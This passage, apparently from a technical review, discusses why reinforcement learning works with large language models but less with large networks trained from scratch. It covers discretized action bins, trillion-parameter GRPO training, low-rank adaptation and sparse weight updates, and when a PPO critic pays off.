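### Choosing actions from bins

Another way to reduce the noise is to change how the policy represents its actions. Bian and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with 41 evenly spaced settings, or bins, for each motor. The policy gives each bin a probability and picks one for each motor separately, so Humanoid's 17 motors need $17 \times 41 = 697$ outputs rather than one for each of the $41^{17}$ possible combinations.

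In the example where every action earns $R$, the mean squared gradient with respect to these outputs is at most $R^2(1 - 1/41)$ per motor, however certain the policy becomes. This comparison is imperfect because one gradient is taken with respect to the mean of an action and the other with respect to the scores that determine the bin probabilities. A more useful measure is the ratio of the average gradient to its variation between batches. Residual connections and layer normalization each raised this ratio, and policies with a higher ratio generally scored higher.

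PPO with both the bins and the new layers needed 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer steps to match the best alternative on robot locomotion and manipulation tasks. The benefit came mostly from the training loss. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers kept the bins but used their average as the mean of a normal distribution. Farebrother and colleagues had found something similar with critics.

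Bian and colleagues then varied the width of the policy from 64 to 512 units, leaving the critic unchanged. On Humanoid, wider policies learned faster, and the largest gain came from widening the policy from 64 units to 128 or 256. The widest policy's final score was about the same as the others' or slightly lower. On a task where a robot arm stacks cubes, wider policies succeeded sooner but ended at about the same success rate.

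So width was far less harmful than in the 2020 study. The new policies differed in both their layers and how they chose actions, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The results also give only a modest reason to enlarge the policy, since the extra units mainly reduced training time.

### Reinforcement learning with a trillion parameters

A language model has the same kind of policy, because it picks each token from a fixed list, but its network is vastly larger. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained two language models to solve mathematics problems, one with 104 billion parameters and the other with a trillion. Both had learned from text, but neither had been fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

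For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. An answer earns one point for being correct and another for following the required format. The training method does without a critic. It follows GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

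If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The two models trained with identical settings. The table shows their results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

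| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 104 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 7.4 billion | 63 billion |
| Training steps | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 83.3% |

The larger model learned from fewer samples and reached a higher score, the reverse of what happened to many large agents trained from scratch. It may not have needed less computation, because it uses about 8.5 times as many parameters for each token. The comparison covers only two models, and the larger one was probably better at mathematics before reinforcement learning began.

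### What pretraining changes

The starting policy is the most important difference. Suppose a correct answer is a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network with random weights would produce it about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get at least one correct answer in 56% of its groups of 16 attempts.

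Tang and colleagues tracked how often the trillion-parameter model could solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate for a single attempt kept rising. They concluded that reinforcement learning first brings out methods the model learned in pretraining, then makes it use them more reliably. They think it can't add mathematical ideas that were missing from the pretraining data. AlphaStar had a similar advantage because it began by imitating human players.

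The smaller model scored about 72% on AIME 2024 after its own reinforcement learning, but 86.2% when the researchers instead trained it to imitate solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. As with Rusu and colleagues' small Atari networks, finding a good policy seems to have been harder than storing it.

Training also changes a language model more gradually than it changes a new robot controller. Tang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002, 150 times lower than the usual 0.0003 for SAC. During the first stage, they penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and they replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps. In tests on the smaller model, training collapsed without this penalty. They removed the penalty in a later stage, after retraining the base model on shortened versions of its best solutions, so it is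 not always necessary.

Because the policy starts out competent and changes slowly, its training data probably change less than those of a robot that falls over at first. This should reduce the risk of plasticity loss, although Tang and colleagues did not test how well their models could still learn new tasks.

### How much of the network has to change

Reinforcement learning may need only a small part of a language model's capacity. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compared ordinary training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank correction, as Zhuang and colleagues later did with large critics. At rank 1, the correction for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, it still did as well as ordinary training when each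 method used a good learning rate. In supervised learning, low-rank corrections fell behind when the dataset was too large for them.

Thinking Machines had expected this because the rewards contain little information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If every answer provides one bit, the run provides about 320,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of a bit for each parameter in the rank-1 correction. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library for training language models, recommends small ranks for reinforcement learning for the same reason.

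Low ranks may also help keep the policy near its starting point. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters moved further from their original policies at higher ranks. At low rank, the models kept their accuracy without a penalty for moving away, although the training runs were short.

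Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how many weights change when reinforcement learning can alter all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they examined ten models and seven algorithms and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed noticeably. Training those weights alone produced nearly the same model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar figures, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed about 85% to 95% of the weights.

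Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had nearly full rank, which is possible even when few weights change. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has only 0.1% nonzero entries, yet its rank is 1,024. Their finding is compatible with the success of rank-1 corrections. They measured the changes that ordinary training happens to make, while the rank-1 study tested whether a much simpler change would work as well, and many different changes to the weights could produce equally good policies.

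Some of the apparent sparsity may come from rounding. Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000002, a weight near 0.02 may have to move in the same direction for about 30 steps before its stored value changes. Supervised fine-tuning often takes larger steps. Tang and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate 35 times higher for their supervised stage than for reinforcement learning. So even if 80% of the stored weights stay the same, that doesn't prove they were unnecessary for training.

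Even if the necessary change is small, a small network could not replace the large one. The rank-1 correction works because billions of frozen weights already turn a problem into useful features.

### When a critic is worth training

Early language-model systems used PPO with a separate critic, but most open-source projects have since switched to GRPO. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Scale Labs, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs. The runs covered two simulated control tasks with small networks, mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and computer tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model that could issue commands for up to 64 turns.

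They varied how much PPO relied on its critic by setting

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode. Since the average number of real rewards in the advantage estimate is $1/(1-\lambda)$, it equals $\alpha H$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate relies on the critic after about a tenth of the episode. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it mostly uses the rewards from whole episodes.

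PPO generally did better when each update used few episodes, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. A critic and a larger batch both reduce noise in the estimate, but the critic also adds its own errors. GRPO finished ahead of the PPO agents that bootstrapped most in 6 of 7 comparisons, but ahead of those that bootstrapped less in only 6 of 16.

The critic helped more on longer and more complex tasks. GRPO with 4 episodes per update beat the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at balancing a pendulum for 5 steps, but it needed 65,536 episodes per update to do so for 200 steps. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at that batch size. On the computer tasks, PPO led with 128 episodes per update and GRPO matched it by 2,048, although each setting had only one run.

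The critic was also worthwhile when computation was limited, because it saved enough episodes to offset the computation needed to train it. With a large budget, GRPO could match PPO using less computation. Wei and colleagues did not test how a critic's size affects these results. They show that heavy bootstrapping has a drawback even when the policy never receives the critic's gradient, and that large batches can make a critic unnecessary.

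### Which explanations language models weaken

Reinforcement learning has improved large language models, so the broadest explanation for small networks, that it can't train large ones, is wrong. Scarce rewards don't always favour a small network either, since about one bit of information per answer was enough to improve a network with a trillion parameters. But that training adjusted skills the network already had from pretraining. It is still reasonable to argue that scarce rewards favour a small network when the network must learn everything from them, especially if it rarely succeeds.

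The computation needed to choose each action is a weaker objection to large networks than it once was, at least for tasks valuable enough to justify it. Tang and colleagues used 320 high-end graphics processors, and their model generated thousands of tokens for a typical answer, which would take too long for controlling a walking robot.

Language models provide little evidence about the problems of SAC and DDPG. GRPO doesn't use a critic, so its success can't show that a large critic would learn well from its own predictions, or that a policy would learn well from such a critic's gradient. Language models also provide only indirect evidence about plasticity, because a pretrained model that changes slowly doesn't have to change as much as a controller learning to walk.

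A more direct test would be to train one large architecture twice with the same rewards, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights. A game such as Craftax would suit this test better than competition mathematics, because even an untrained agent sometimes scores in Craftax, whereas the random network would almost never earn a reward in mathematics. If the large network beat a small one only when pretrained, the starting weights would explain most of the difference between language models and other reinforcement learning agents.
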